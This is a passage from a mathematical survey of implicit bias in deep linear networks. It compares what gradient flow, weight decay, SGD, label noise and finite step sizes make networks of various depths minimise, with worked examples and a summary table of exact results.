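The theorems on implicit bias assume that training ends at an interpolant, which is harder to justify for L ≥ 3. Suppose training has stalled at a matrix whose rank is too low, and a new component could lower the loss. Giving each of the L factors a new part of size ε changes the product by order ε^L. At L = 2 the loss therefore falls in proportion to ε², so the stalled point is a strict saddle, which training avoids from almost every start. At L ≥ 3 the loss falls by order ε³ or smaller, so the curvature in that direction is zero and this guarantee no longer applies.

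Nguegnang, Rauhut and Terstiege (2021), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks*, study ordinary regression in which the training inputs span the whole input space. They prove that, with suitable step sizes, gradient descent from almost every starting point converges to a global minimum if L = 2. If L ≥ 3, they prove that it converges to a best fit among matrices of some fixed rank. The theorem does not determine that rank, but they conjecture that it is always the largest possible.

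Luo, Gao and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger result for four layers in *Global Convergence of Four-Layer Matrix Factorization Under Random Initialization*. They show that gradient descent from small Gaussian weights brings the loss as close to zero as desired, in a number of steps polynomial in the dimension and the inverse of the starting scale. They assume a fully observed square target whose singular values are all equal, and they add a penalty to the loss that keeps neighbouring layers nearly balanced.

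Their theorem holds with high probability for complex weights, but with probability of only about one half for real weights. As in Razin and Cohen's completion problem, the sign of the determinant matters, and a random real start has the wrong sign half the time. Complex weights avoid this problem because a complex determinant can go around zero instead of crossing it. The theorem establishes convergence, but it cannot show low-rank phases because its target has equal singular values, which give no order for learning the components.

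### Recovery from few measurements

The most direct evidence that depth helps comes from recovery experiments. Chou and colleagues trained networks with L = 2, 3 and 4 layers from a small initialization on Gaussian measurements of 20×20 matrices of rank 2. The networks with three and four layers needed only slightly more measurements than the matrix's 76 degrees of freedom, while those with two layers needed considerably more. Existing proofs of recovery from random measurements cover only L = 2, and Chou and colleagues list L ≥ 3 as an open problem.

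The matrix completion experiments of Arora and colleagues show the same pattern. With few observed entries, networks with three and four layers had much lower error than two-layer networks. The three- and four-layer results were almost identical, as the estimates above suggest.

These experiments leave open whether depth changes the matrix that training approaches as α goes to 0, or only how small α must be to get near it. Smaller initializations had changed only their two-layer results, so Arora and colleagues allowed that two layers might eventually match three, but only from initializations far smaller than those customary in deep learning. The estimate of 6 × 10^-16 for a two-layer network shows how small they could need to be.

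## Which exact results carry over to deeper networks

Without a penalty on the squared weights, a network of depth L > 2 does not always minimise the Schatten-2/L quantity. Arora and colleagues showed this for commuting measurements, where the depth-2 limit has a proof. The Schatten-2/L quantity was a natural guess if deeper networks prefer lower rank, because it equals the nuclear norm at L = 2 and approaches the rank as layers are added. It does matter when training penalises the squared weights, as the next section explains, because the smallest sum of squared weights among all ways to write W as a product of L wide enough factors is L times the Schatten-2/L quantity of W.

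### The nuclear norm at every depth

Their theorem covers L ≥ 3 square factors that all start at the same positive multiple of the identity, so that the product starts at αI. It assumes that the measurement matrices are symmetric, linearly independent and commuting. If the end point of gradient flow converges, as α goes to 0, to a matrix that fits the data, then that matrix has the least nuclear norm among all positive semidefinite matrices that fit the data. The conditions and conclusion are the same as at L = 2.

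The proof begins like the depth-2 proof. Commuting matrices share a basis of eigenvectors, and W starts diagonal in that basis and stays diagonal. Its k-th eigenvalue x_k follows

dx_k/dt = −L x_k^(2−2/L) g_k,

where g_k is the k-th eigenvalue of G. Let a_k be minus the integral of g_k over time, which is the k-th eigenvalue of A*(s_t). At L = 2 the solution is the exponential α exp(2a_k). For L ≥ 3 it is a power law:

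x_k = α [1 − (L − 2) α^(1−2/L) a_k]^(−L/(L−2)).

An exponential is finite for every a_k, but this expression blows up when the bracket reaches zero. In a run that converges, the bracket therefore stays positive. Set ν = (L − 2) α^(1−2/L) s_∞. The k-th eigenvalue of A*(ν) is then

1 − (α/x_k)^(1−2/L).

The duality argument now applies again. Every eigenvalue of A*(ν) is below 1, so I − A*(ν) is positive definite for every α, whereas at L = 2 an eigenvalue could exceed 1 by a vanishing amount. Wherever x_k tends to a positive number, the corresponding eigenvalue tends to 1. So if X̂ is the limit of the end points, trace((I − A*(ν))X̂) tends to zero. Therefore no positive semidefinite interpolant has a smaller trace than X̂. In the example with A = diag(2, 1) and y = 2, a four-layer run from α = 0.0001 gives ν = 0.495, close to the limiting value of 1/2.

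The same formula describes the end point for positive α. It is the optimality condition for minimising

trace(X) − (L/2) α^(1−2/L) · (Schatten-2/L quantity of X)

over all positive semidefinite interpolants. The Schatten quantity from the original guess does appear, but with a minus sign. When several interpolants have nearly the same trace, training from αI prefers the one whose Schatten-2/L quantity is largest, which means the one with the most evenly spread eigenvalues. The entropy term plays this role at L = 2.

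### A limit that no Schatten quantity allows

Arora and colleagues make the conflict with the guess explicit in a small problem. For matrices of size d ≥ 3, they choose diagonal measurements that impose

W_11 = W_22 and W_11 = W_kk + 1 for k = 3, ..., d.

A positive semidefinite matrix has no negative diagonal entries, so W_11 and W_22 are at least 1, and the least possible trace is 2. When training starts from a multiple of the identity, W stays diagonal, and the only diagonal interpolant with trace 2 is diag(1, 1, 0, ..., 0). By the theorem, this is the limit at every depth. For d = 3, a three-layer run from α = 0.001 ends at about diag(1.00005, 1.00005, 0.00005).

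Now put a small number ε in positions (1, 2) and (2, 1). The measurements read only the diagonal, so the new matrix still fits. Its nonzero eigenvalues are 1 + ε and 1 − ε, and its trace is still 2. But for every p between 0 and 1,

(1 + ε)^p + (1 − ε)^p < 2,

because the function x^p is strictly concave. For p = 1/2 and ε = 0.5 the left side is 1.93, and at ε = 1, where the rank drops to 1, it is 1.41. Since ε can be as small as we like, the limit of training is not even a local minimum of any Schatten-p quantity with p < 1.

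This shows that training from small multiples of the identity does not always minimize a Schatten quantity. Deep networks may still find low-rank solutions in other problems or from other starting points.

### Why depth still helps in experiments

Arora and colleagues noticed that their theorem was hard to reconcile with their experiments. If the commuting theorem at L = 2 is evidence that two-layer networks minimise the nuclear norm in general, then the version for deeper networks is equally good evidence for every depth. But deeper networks had done much better than the two-layer ones in their completion experiments, so they concluded that the commuting case was a poor guide to the general one.

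The order of limits explains part of the conflict. The theorem first takes training time to infinity and then takes α to 0. Two networks can have the same limit and still differ greatly at every α used in practice.

Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, measure this distance exactly for diagonal networks. Each coefficient is x_i = u_i^L − v_i^L, and every u_i^L and v_i^L starts at α, so the network computes zero at first. For L ≥ 3, each of the two terms follows the power law above, with opposite signs for a_i, which gives

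x_i = α h_L(z_i), where h_L(z) = (1 − z)^(−L/(L−2)) − (1 + z)^(−L/(L−2)),

and z_i is proportional to a_i. The vector z stays in the span of the data vectors. So training minimises the potential whose derivative in x_i is h_L^(−1)(x_i/α), as Woodworth and colleagues had found. This derivative is nearly proportional to x_i when x_i is small compared with α, as for the squared Euclidean length. When x_i is large it approaches 1 or −1, as for the l1 norm. The l1 norm is therefore the limit as α goes to 0 at every depth L ≥ 2.

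Suppose the l1 problem has a unique solution x*. Matt and Stöger define a constant ρ between 0 and 1 from the directions in which x* can move without changing any measurement. For each direction, divide the rate at which the nonzero coordinates of x* lose l1 norm by the rate at which the other coordinates gain it. The largest such ratio is ρ. If ρ is close to 1, some other interpolant is almost as good as x*. They prove upper and lower bounds on the error, with these results:

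- at L = 2, the distance from x* shrinks like α^(1−ρ);
- at L ≥ 3, it shrinks in proportion to α, with a constant that contains the factor h_L(ρ).

For the equation x_1 + 2x_2 = 1, ρ is 1/2. When training starts from α = 0.0001, x_1 should be 0 but ends at about 0.007 for L = 2, 0.0006 for L = 3 and 0.0003 for L = 4.

The lecture notes *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) state that a two-layer network needs an exponentially small α to reach the l1 regime. The new rate is milder for any fixed problem, but as ρ approaches 1 it becomes just as demanding. With ρ = 0.9, α^(1−ρ) falls to 0.01 only at α = 10^-20, while the factor αh_L(ρ) reaches 0.01 at α = 10^-5 for L = 3 and 10^-4 for L = 4.

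Measurement noise creates such cases. Matt and Stöger took 60 random measurements of a vector with 300 coordinates, five of them nonzero. Noise gave the l1 solution many more nonzero coordinates, and the slow convergence at L = 2 indicated a ρ close to 1. With 3 per cent noise, the L = 2 solution estimated the true vector less accurately than l1 minimisation did, even at α = 10^-7, whereas the L ≥ 3 solutions were already as accurate as l1 minimisation at much larger α. Matt and Stöger computed these solutions by mirror descent on the potentials rather than by training the networks, so the comparison leaves out any effect of finite step sizes on the weights.

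Finite initialization can't fully explain the gap from the minimum nuclear norm. In the matrix completion experiments, smaller initializations moved the two-layer results further from that minimum. Measurements in matrix completion generally do not commute, so neither theorem applies.

Depth can also change the limit itself, even when the measurements commute. Take the 2×2 problem in which both observed diagonal entries are 1, and let the factors be balanced with a product that starts at α times

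[1, 0.5; 0.5, 1].

The two diagonal entries of W stay equal, so G is a multiple of the identity and acts equally on both eigenvalues of W, which start at 1.5α and 0.5α. At L = 2 the eigenvalues keep their ratio, and the off-diagonal entry ends at 0.5 for every α. At L = 3 the larger eigenvalue grows faster relative to its size. The off-diagonal entry ends at 0.94 from α = 0.01 and at 0.999 from α = 0.0001, so the limit as α → 0 has rank 1. The L = 2 and L = 3 results both have trace 2, so their nuclear norms are equal. Starting from αI, the limit is the identity matrix at every depth. The theorem's start at a multiple of the identity is therefore a special case for L ≥ 3, where any nonzero correlation in the start that stays fixed as α shrinks changes the limit.

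### Diagonal networks whose layers start differently

Vardi lists exact regularisers for regression with two kinds of linear network, diagonal and fully connected. For diagonal networks, recent work has removed most restrictions on the initial weights. Labarrière and colleagues let each of the L layers have its own weights. For a given coordinate, the squares of the L weights all change at the same rate, so their differences stay constant. Only the weight that starts smallest in absolute value can cross zero, and the coefficient changes sign only when that weight does.

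The result requires each coordinate to have a single smallest weight at the start. Random weights satisfy this with probability one, but identical layers do not. Under this condition, the parametrisation is commuting and the coefficients follow a mirror flow, so a run that fits the data ends at the interpolant closest to the start in the Bregman divergence of the flow's potential. The method gives no general formula for this potential when L > 2, but it does show that after time t the loss exceeds its minimum by at most 1/t times this divergence between the start and a minimiser.

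*Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* works out what happens as such a start shrinks. Suppose L = 3 and the weights of one coordinate start at ε(a, b, c), where a and b are positive and c is smallest in absolute value. While the network's output is near zero, the pull on this coordinate is nearly constant. The time the coordinate needs to reach ordinary size is then a distance divided by a speed. The speed is ε times the size of the pull, and the distance to positive values is

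t^+ = ∫ from c to ∞ of dx / (√(x² + a² − c²) √(x² + b² − c²)).

The distance to negative values, t^−, is the same integral from −∞ to c. The paper proves that, as ε goes to 0, the end point minimises the sum over coordinates of t^+ times each coordinate's positive part plus t^− times its negative part.

This modified l1 norm can weight positive and negative coefficients differently. For (a, b, c) = (1, 1, 0.5), the distances are 1.21 and 2.42, so a negative coefficient counts twice as much as a positive one of the same size. If both coordinates start this way and we train on x_1 − 1.5x_2 = 1, the modified norm is 1.21 at the solution (1, 0) and 1.61 at (0, −2/3). Training therefore approaches (1, 0), although (0, −2/3) has the smaller l1 norm.

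The theorem also describes the path the flow takes. As ε shrinks, the flow passes near every point produced by a step-by-step rule that generalises one by Pesme and Flammarion. In both rules, a coordinate must reach a threshold before it becomes nonzero, but the thresholds are 1 and −1 in their rule and t^+ and −t^− here. The theorem assumes that the equations have a solution, that no two coordinates reach their thresholds at the same moment, and that a further condition excluding borderline cases holds.

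### Networks that are diagonal after a rotation

Yun and colleagues extend the diagonal results to what they call orthogonally decomposable networks. Write the weights of layer l as one vector w_l. The network belongs to this class if its output on the input x is

Σ_j (Sx)_j (u_1j · w_1)(u_2j · w_2) ... (u_Lj · w_L),

where S is a fixed matrix with full column rank and, for each layer l, the vectors u_l1, u_l2, ... are orthonormal and do not depend on x. Rotating the weights then turns the network into a diagonal one that acts on Sx. For an ordinary diagonal network S is the identity. For a convolutional network whose filters are as long as the input, S is the discrete Fourier transform, up to scale. Matrix sensing with commuting measurements also fits this form, because the measurements share an eigenbasis. Fully connected networks generally do not, since the directions that matter in their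 layers change with the input.

In regression, Yun and colleagues start the last layer at zero and give every other layer the component αη_j along u_lj, where no η_j is zero. (Here α measures the weights.) They prove, without assuming convergence, that training reaches an interpolant and that it minimises an explicit potential. Let β_j be the coefficient of (Sx)_j. As α goes to 0, the potential approaches a multiple of

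Σ_j |β_j| / |η_j|^(L−2),

and as α goes to infinity it approaches a multiple of Σ_j β_j² / η_j^(2L−2).

The shape of the initialization drops out at L = 2, where the weights in the first sum are all 1, but it matters at L ≥ 3. For x_1 + 2x_2 = 1 and L = 3, as the initialization shrinks to zero, training reaches (1, 0) instead of (0, 1/2) whenever η_1 is more than twice η_2. The commuting theorem is affected in a similar way. If the factors are balanced and the product starts at α times a matrix that is diagonal in the shared basis with unequal entries, a network with L ≥ 3 minimises a weighted trace. The depth-2 theorem's guarantee for every full-rank initialization therefore does not carry over.

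For matrix sensing with commuting measurement matrices and at most as many measurements as rows, Yun and colleagues initialize the first L − 1 factors at αI and the last at zero. The limit of training is an interpolant of least nuclear norm as α goes to 0, and of least Frobenius norm as α goes to infinity. The product can acquire negative eigenvalues, so the result doesn't require a positive semidefinite interpolant. Their regression theorem requires S and the vectors u_lj to be real, so it covers convolutional networks only when the data and initial weights have symmetries that make their Fourier transforms real.

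### Classification, where the exponent 2/L is correct

In classification, each example has a label y_i of 1 or −1, and the network classifies it correctly when the margin y_i (x_i · β) is positive. With the exponential loss, which sums exp(−margin) over the examples, no finite β reaches zero loss. If some β separates the data, training drives β to infinity, so the question is which direction it takes.

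Take a diagonal network of depth L. The differences between the squared weights of its layers are constant, while the weights that matter grow without limit. Eventually the L weights behind such a coefficient β_i all have size close to |β_i|^(1/L), and the sum of squared weights is close to L Σ_i |β_i|^(2/L). General results for networks of this type show that the direction of the weights approaches a stationary point of the problem of minimising the sum of squares while keeping every margin at least 1. Training therefore approaches a stationary point of

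minimise Σ_i |β_i|^(2/L) subject to y_i (x_i · β) ≥ 1 for every example.

In regression the weights stop at a finite size, so the constant differences never become negligible and the solution depends on the initialization. This is why the guess about 2/L is right here but wrong for regression.

Yun and colleagues prove the classification result for all orthogonally decomposable networks, with the sum taken over the coefficients of Sx. They assume that, along every u_lj, every earlier layer starts with a larger component than the final layer, which guarantees that the loss goes to zero. They also assume that the gradient converges in direction. They claimed in the published version that this second assumption was unnecessary, but have since corrected that claim. For fully connected networks with one output, the limit at every depth is the direction of the vector with the least Euclidean length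 that separates the data with a fixed margin.

For L ≥ 3 the problem is not convex and can have several stationary points, so the starting weights still matter. With the single example (1, 2), labelled 1, both (1, 0) and (0, 1/2) are stationary at L = 3, and (0, 1/2) has the smaller sum. *Minor First, Major Last* (Moon, Si and Yun, 2026) solves the one-example case at any depth for a different optimiser, and setting that optimiser's perturbation to zero gives a formula for gradient flow. When all layers start at the same positive vector η, the direction approaches the axis of the coordinate with the largest μ_j η_j^(L−2), where μ_j is the j-th entry of the example. From η = (3, 1) at L = 3 these values are 3 and 2, so the direction approaches (1, 0).

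Reaching these limits can also require training to an extremely small loss. In *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020) start every weight of a diagonal network at a large α, arranged so that the output is zero, and stop when the loss reaches ε. They show that the network still finds the solution with the least Euclidean length, as direct training does, until ε is of order exp(−α^L), up to a constant in the exponent. For weights that start at 5 and L = 3, that is about 10^-54. Around this loss, and as long as the examples with the smallest margin stay the same, the direction minimises the regression potential, which lies between the Euclidean length and the l1 norm. The exponent 2/L appears only when ε goes to 0 at a fixed α. Similarly, Yun and colleagues trained on a two-example problem to a loss of about 0.00001, and the direction still depended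 clearly on the starting weights.

The table collects the exact results for regression, sensing and classification, and "small start" means the limit of vanishing initialisation after training has finished.

| Setting | Depth | What training minimises | Main conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, fully connected, one output | L ≥ 2 | Euclidean length | small start, loss goes to zero | Yun and colleagues |
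| Commuting sensing, positive semidefinite product | L = 2 | nuclear norm | small multiple of the identity, limit exists and fits | Gunasekar and colleagues |
| Commuting sensing, positive semidefinite product | L ≥ 3 | nuclear norm | small multiple of the identity, limit exists and fits | Arora and colleagues |
| Commuting sensing, eigenvalues of either sign | L ≥ 2 | potential between nuclear and Frobenius norms | last factor zero, others αI | Yun and colleagues |
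| Regression, diagonal, x_i = u_i^L − v_i^L | L ≥ 2 | potential between l1 norm and Euclidean length | equal weights at the start, training fits the data | Woodworth and colleagues; Matt and Stöger |
| Regression, diagonal, separate layers | L ≥ 3 | l1 norm with weights t^+ and t^− | small start, one smallest layer per coordinate, no ties | *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* |
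| Regression, orthogonally decomposable | L ≥ 2 | potential between weighted l1 and weighted Euclidean norms | last layer zero, others equal after rotation, real S | Yun and colleagues |
| Classification, orthogonally decomposable | L ≥ 2 | Σ_j \|β_j\|^(2/L), stationary point only | separable data, last layer smallest, gradient direction converges | Yun and colleagues |
| Classification, fully connected, one output | L ≥ 2 | Euclidean length | training separates the data | Yun and colleagues |

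## How weight decay, noise and other optimisers change the answer

The results so far concern gradient flow on the loss alone, where any preference among interpolants comes from the path taken during training. Practical training usually adds a penalty on large weights, takes steps of finite size and estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, and it often uses an update rule other than gradient descent. Each of these can add its own preference, so a low-rank result from an ordinary training run need not come from depth or small initialisation.

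In a network with two scalar weights that computes uvx, trained on the input x = 1, gradient flow conserves u² − v², so its initial value persists throughout training. Adding a penalty λ(u² + v²) to the loss makes u² − v² decay exponentially at rate 4λ. A gradient step of size η with error r multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²r². The penalty and the finite step size therefore both erase information about the starting weights, which the initialisation view relies on. The penalty keeps erasing it for as long as training lasts, but finite steps stop doing so once the error reaches zero.

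### Weight decay as a penalty on the product matrix

Weight decay adds λ times the sum of all squared weights to the loss. The data loss depends only on the product W, so for each W the penalty comes down to the cheapest way of writing W as a product of L factors. If the hidden layers are at least as wide as the rank of W, the least possible sum of squared weights is

L · (σ_1^(2/L) + σ_2^(2/L) + ...),

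or L times the Schatten-2/L quantity of W.

If W = UΣV^T is the singular value decomposition, the layers reach this value when W_L = UΣ^(1/L), W_1 = Σ^(1/L)V^T and every middle layer is Σ^(1/L). Each layer has the same singular values, σ_i^(1/L), so its squared Frobenius norm is the sum of σ_i^(2/L).

No other factorisation is cheaper, for the following reasons.

1. The product of the k largest singular values of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches k-dimensional volumes. A product of matrices cannot stretch a volume more than its factors can in turn. So for every k, σ_1(W) ... σ_k(W) is at most π_1 ... π_k, where π_i is the product over all layers of σ_i(W_l).
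2. These inequalities carry over to sums of powers: the sum of σ_i(W)^p is at most the sum of π_i^p for every p > 0. To see this, take logarithms and bound the convex function e^(px) from below by its tangent at each log σ_i(W). The slopes of these tangents are positive and decrease with i, so summation by parts gives the result.
3. For p = 2/L, π_i^(2/L) is the geometric mean of the L numbers σ_i(W_l)², which is at most their average. Summing over i shows that the Schatten-2/L quantity of W is at most 1/L times the sum of squared weights.

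*Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) credits the identity to Shang and colleagues in 2020. The representation cost is twice the nuclear norm at L = 2. It is not convex for L > 2 (*Representation Costs in Data Science*, 2026).

In the 2×2 completion problem from the first section, with rows (1, 2) and (2, z), the best penalised solution depends on depth. As λ goes to 0, it approaches the interpolant with the smallest Schatten-2/L quantity, which has z = 0 for L = 1, z = 1 for L = 2 and z = 4 for every L ≥ 3. At L = 3, for example, this quantity is 3.08 at z = 1 and 2.92 at z = 4. Weight decay therefore has the effect that the Schatten guess predicted for plain training, although gradient flow without a penalty does not follow that rule in general.

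### Several minima, one of them at zero

Wang and Jacot (2023) point out in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* that, with L = 2, the penalised loss has only global minima and strict saddles. Gradient descent from a random start therefore solves the problem with a nuclear-norm penalty, whether or not the measurements commute. If λ goes to 0 after training has finished, the solution approaches an interpolant of least nuclear norm. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that training without a penalty would do the same.

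Deeper networks behave differently because a small singular value is expensive. Raising a singular value from 0 to s lowers the data loss by an amount of order s, but costs λL s^(2/L), which is much larger when s is small and L ≥ 3. In a balanced network, a singular value σ with a constant pull μ follows

dσ/dt = Lσ(μσ^(1−2/L) − 2λ).

A singular value of W grows only if it starts above (2λ/μ)^(L/(L−2)), and otherwise decays to zero. For μ = 1 and λ = 0.01, the threshold is 8 × 10^-6 at L = 3 and 4 × 10^-4 at L = 4, which correspond to 0.02 and 0.14 for each layer's singular value. If λ is fixed and the initialisation scale α goes to zero, training therefore ends at W = 0, whatever the data. Studying the limits of small α and small λ together requires λ to shrink fast enough as α does.

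Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022) prove in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* that with one output and weight decay, zero is a local minimum whenever L ≥ 3. At L = 2, zero is either a saddle or the global minimum. For example, in the scalar two-layer network with target 1, it is the global minimum only if λ ≥ 1/2. They warn that common initialisation schemes can start a deep network inside the basin around zero, and that this is more likely when inputs and outputs are weakly correlated.

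The same reasoning applies at other ranks. Without weight decay, training eventually moves away from a matrix whose rank is too low, but with weight decay and L ≥ 3 such a matrix can be a local minimum. Wang and Jacot sort the local minima in matrix completion by whether their rank is below, equal to or above the smallest rank that fits the data. Training with a small λ avoids minima whose rank is too low, provided that training from the same start without weight decay would fit the data. Minima whose rank is too high are harder to avoid, and gradient descent from a Gaussian start has a positive probability of ending at any local minimum.

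Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a random sample of the data at each step, can leave the high-rank minima. Wang and Jacot study SGD that uses one observed entry per step, drawn at random with replacement. They prove that for L ≥ 3 and small enough λ and η, SGD can move from a minimum to one of lower rank but never back. By chance, SGD eventually draws entries from only r of the output coordinates for a long stretch. Meanwhile, only the penalty acts on the remaining coordinates, and their weights shrink towards zero. Once a singular value is small enough, the penalty outweighs the effect of the data on it, so the singular value cannot grow back.

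Such a stretch must last about 1/(λη) steps, up to logarithms, so the proof guarantees only a tiny probability, about (1/2)^50 or 10^-15 for a 2×2 problem with λ = 0.1 and η = 0.2. Yet in an experiment with these values and L = 3, the matrix dropped to rank 1 after about 2,000 steps. Wang and Jacot started new runs from different points in this one, using much smaller λ and η to fit the data closely. Only the runs started after the drop predicted the missing entry correctly. In a second test, none of five three-layer networks dropped in rank within 5,000 steps, but all five four-layer networks did.

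The theorem also implies that SGD with weight decay eventually reaches rank 1 or lower, even when fitting the data requires a higher rank. The low rank is therefore useful only if training stops, or the weight decay λ is reduced, at the right time.

### Low-rank classifiers without a penalty

In classification, the same quantity appears even without an added penalty, as the previous section showed for diagonal networks. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) studies linear networks with orthogonal inputs and K classes, trained on cross-entropy, the standard loss for several classes. Once the loss is low enough, the direction of the weights again approaches a stationary point of the problem of minimising the sum of squared weights while each correct class outscores every other class by at least 1. By the identity, this means minimising the Schatten-2/L quantity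 of the matrix of scores.

Trained classifiers often show neural collapse, in which the K classes point to the corners of a regular simplex and the score matrix has rank K − 1. Two alternatives have lower rank. One puts the classes in pairs at opposite ends of K/2 perpendicular axes, and the other spaces them evenly around a circle. The table gives the Schatten-2/L quantity for K = 10, with each score matrix scaled so that its smallest margin is 1.

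| L | Simplex (nine singular values of 1) | Pairs (five of 2) | Circle (two of 26.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 10 | 52.4 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.9 | 17.6 |
| 4 | 9 | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| 6 | 9 | 6.3 | 5.9 |

Garrod and colleagues prove that the simplex stops being the best solution at L = 3 if there are at least six classes, and at L ≥ 4 if there are at least four. It remains a local optimum. As L goes to infinity, the circle is optimal among positive semidefinite score matrices with equally long features. (Their own L is one lower, because they do not count the feature matrix as a layer.)

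*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) compares the circle and the simplex under weight decay. With class vectors of length 1, the circle has the smaller Schatten-p quantity for every p < 2. At K = 10, its nuclear norm is 4.5 and the simplex's is 9.5, but this compares only the penalty term. Neighbouring classes on a circle are close together, so at equal margins and L = 2 the simplex has the smaller penalty, as the table shows.

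Low-rank classifiers are nevertheless uncommon in practice. Garrod and colleagues attribute this to width, because early training moves a very wide network with random initial weights towards the simplex, which has its own basin of attraction. In their experiments with ten classes, the effective rank of the trained score matrix fell as depth increased.

### Flat solutions and the nuclear norm

Some optimisers are biased toward flat solutions, where small changes to the weights change the loss very little. A common measure of sharpness is the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. In *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization*, Gatmiry, Reddi and colleagues (2023) worked out which product matrix W has the flattest weights.

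Suppose the loss is half the mean squared error over m measurements. At an interpolant all errors are zero, so the trace of the Hessian is the average, over the measurements, of the squared length of the gradient of trace(A_i^T W) with respect to the weights. For layer l this gradient is P_l^T A_i Q_l^T, where P_l is again the product of the layers above and Q_l the product of those below. Suppose also that the measurements have the restricted isometry property (RIP) for rank 1 with constant δ. Each entry of P_l^T A_i Q_l^T is a measurement of a rank-1 matrix, so the average of |P_l^T A_i Q_l^T|² is within a factor 1 ± δ of |P_l|²|Q_l|², where |·| is the Frobenius norm.

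The trace is therefore close to the sum of |P_l|²|Q_l|² over the L layers. This sum is at least L times the geometric mean of its terms. In the product of all the terms, pair P_l with Q_(l+1). Their matrix product is W, so |P_l||Q_(l+1)| is at least the nuclear norm of W, by the L = 2 case of the weight-decay identity. Only the two empty products are left over, and they contribute the input and output dimensions d_0 and d_L. Gatmiry and colleagues construct weights that turn these inequalities into equalities, so the smallest trace for a given W is

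L (d_0 d_L)^(1/L) · (nuclear norm of W)^(2 − 2/L),

up to a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. The exponent is positive for every L ≥ 2, so the flattest interpolant nearly minimises the nuclear norm at every depth above 1. Its nuclear norm exceeds the minimum by a factor of at most (1 + δ)/(1 − δ), or 1.22 for δ = 0.1.

RIP for rank 1 requires a number of Gaussian measurements proportional to d_0 + d_L, which can be too few to recover a matrix of higher rank. Flatness can therefore favour a small nuclear norm when data are scarce, the setting where Arora and colleagues found that plain training moved away from minimising the nuclear norm.

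Without RIP, the flattest solution can differ from the one with the least nuclear norm. For L = 2, Gatmiry and colleagues credit Ding and colleagues (2022) with an exact formula, in which the smallest trace is twice the nuclear norm of B_1 W B_2. Here B_1 is the square root of the average of A_i A_i^T, and B_2 is the square root of the average of A_i^T A_i. In matrix completion, B_1 and B_2 are diagonal and weight each row and column by the square root of its share of the observed entries. In the 2×2 problem with z unobserved, the flattest solution is z = 2, while the least nuclear norm solution is z = 1.

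With a single measurement, the preference for low rank can even reverse. If A is the identity and W is positive semidefinite, the smallest Hessian trace is L times the sum of σ_i^(2−2/L). When L = 3 and W has trace 1, that sum is 1 for diag(1, 0) and 0.79 for diag(0.5, 0.5), so the flattest solution has the higher rank. Diagonal networks are also a poor guide to full ones, because the Hessian of a full network includes the off-diagonal weights even where they are zero. The flattest solutions of a diagonal network minimise a Schatten quantity with exponent 2 − 2/L for a rescaled matrix, so the preference for sparse solutions fades with depth.

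The optimiser most closely linked to this preference is label-noise SGD, which adds fresh random noise to the targets at every step. In the scalar network, this noise keeps the errors from settling at zero, so each step multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²r², where r is the error at that step. With η = 0.01 and noise of variance 1, u² − v² shrinks by a factor of e about every 10,000 steps. The weights drift to u = v, where u² + v², the trace of the Hessian, is smallest for the given product. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021) derives the general result that, for small step sizes, label-noise SGD first fits the data and then moves along the set of solutions by gradient flow on the trace of the Hessian, over a number of steps of order 1/η². Gatmiry and colleagues also name 1-SAM, which is sharpness-aware minimisation on one example at a time and computes each gradient at a point shifted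 slightly in a direction that increases the loss.

The theorem of Gatmiry and colleagues describes the flattest solution but does not prove that these optimisers reach it. They trained networks of depth 2, 3, 5 and 10 on 600 Gaussian measurements of a 60×60 matrix of rank 3. With label noise, the trace of the Hessian and the nuclear norm fell together, and the nuclear norm approached the minimum they had computed by convex optimisation. Mini-batch SGD without label noise ended with a much larger test error.

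Label noise can also undo the effect of a large initialisation. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) start a very wide network with one output in the kernel regime, where the weights normally hardly move. They prove that label noise makes the second layer oscillate, which gradually shrinks the first layer until the network leaves that regime. The neurons then align with the solution that generated the data.

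### Finite steps

Gradient descent with a finite step size η takes X out of the curved family of matrices that the proof for commuting measurements relies on. Each step multiplies by I − ηG, where gradient flow would multiply by exp(−ηG), and this causes an error of order η² in the logarithm of each eigenvalue of X. Growth from α takes a number of steps proportional to log(1/α)/η, so the errors add up to order η log(1/α), which increases as the initialisation shrinks at a fixed step size.

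The errors can change the rank of the solution. Take the earlier diagonal problem with x_1 + x_2 + x_3 = 1 and x_2 + 2x_3 = 1, whose solutions (t, 1 − 2t, t) all have trace 1. Gradient flow from αI keeps x_1x_3 = x_2² and ends at t = 1/3 for every α. A finite step instead multiplies x_1x_3/x_2² by

[1 − η²r_2²/(1 − ηg_2)²]²,

where r_2 is the error on the second equation and g_2 is the second diagonal entry of G. This factor is below 1 until the run fits that equation. With η = 0.1, training ends at t ≈ 0.30 from α = 10^-8 and at about 0.02 from α = 10^-100. The limit as α → 0 at this step size is (0, 1, 0), which has rank 1, while the flow gives rank 3. The trace is the same in both cases, so here finite steps change only how training breaks the tie.

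### Sampling noise

Mini-batches also weaken the influence of the start. Lyu and Zhu (2023), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Rank-1 Linear Neural Network*, prove this for networks with one output in which each weight matrix except the last is a product of two trained vectors, u_k v_k^T. For comparison, they first solve gradient flow on an ordinary balanced network of any depth with one output. If the run fits the data, it ends at the interpolant β that minimises

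(L/(L+1)) |β|^((L+1)/L) − β · β_0/|β_0|^((L−1)/L),

where β_0 is the starting product. At L = 2 this contains the potential (2/3)|β|^(3/2) from the section on initialisation. The second term pulls the solution towards the starting direction. An L-layer rank-1 network follows the same rule as an ordinary network with 2L − 1 layers.

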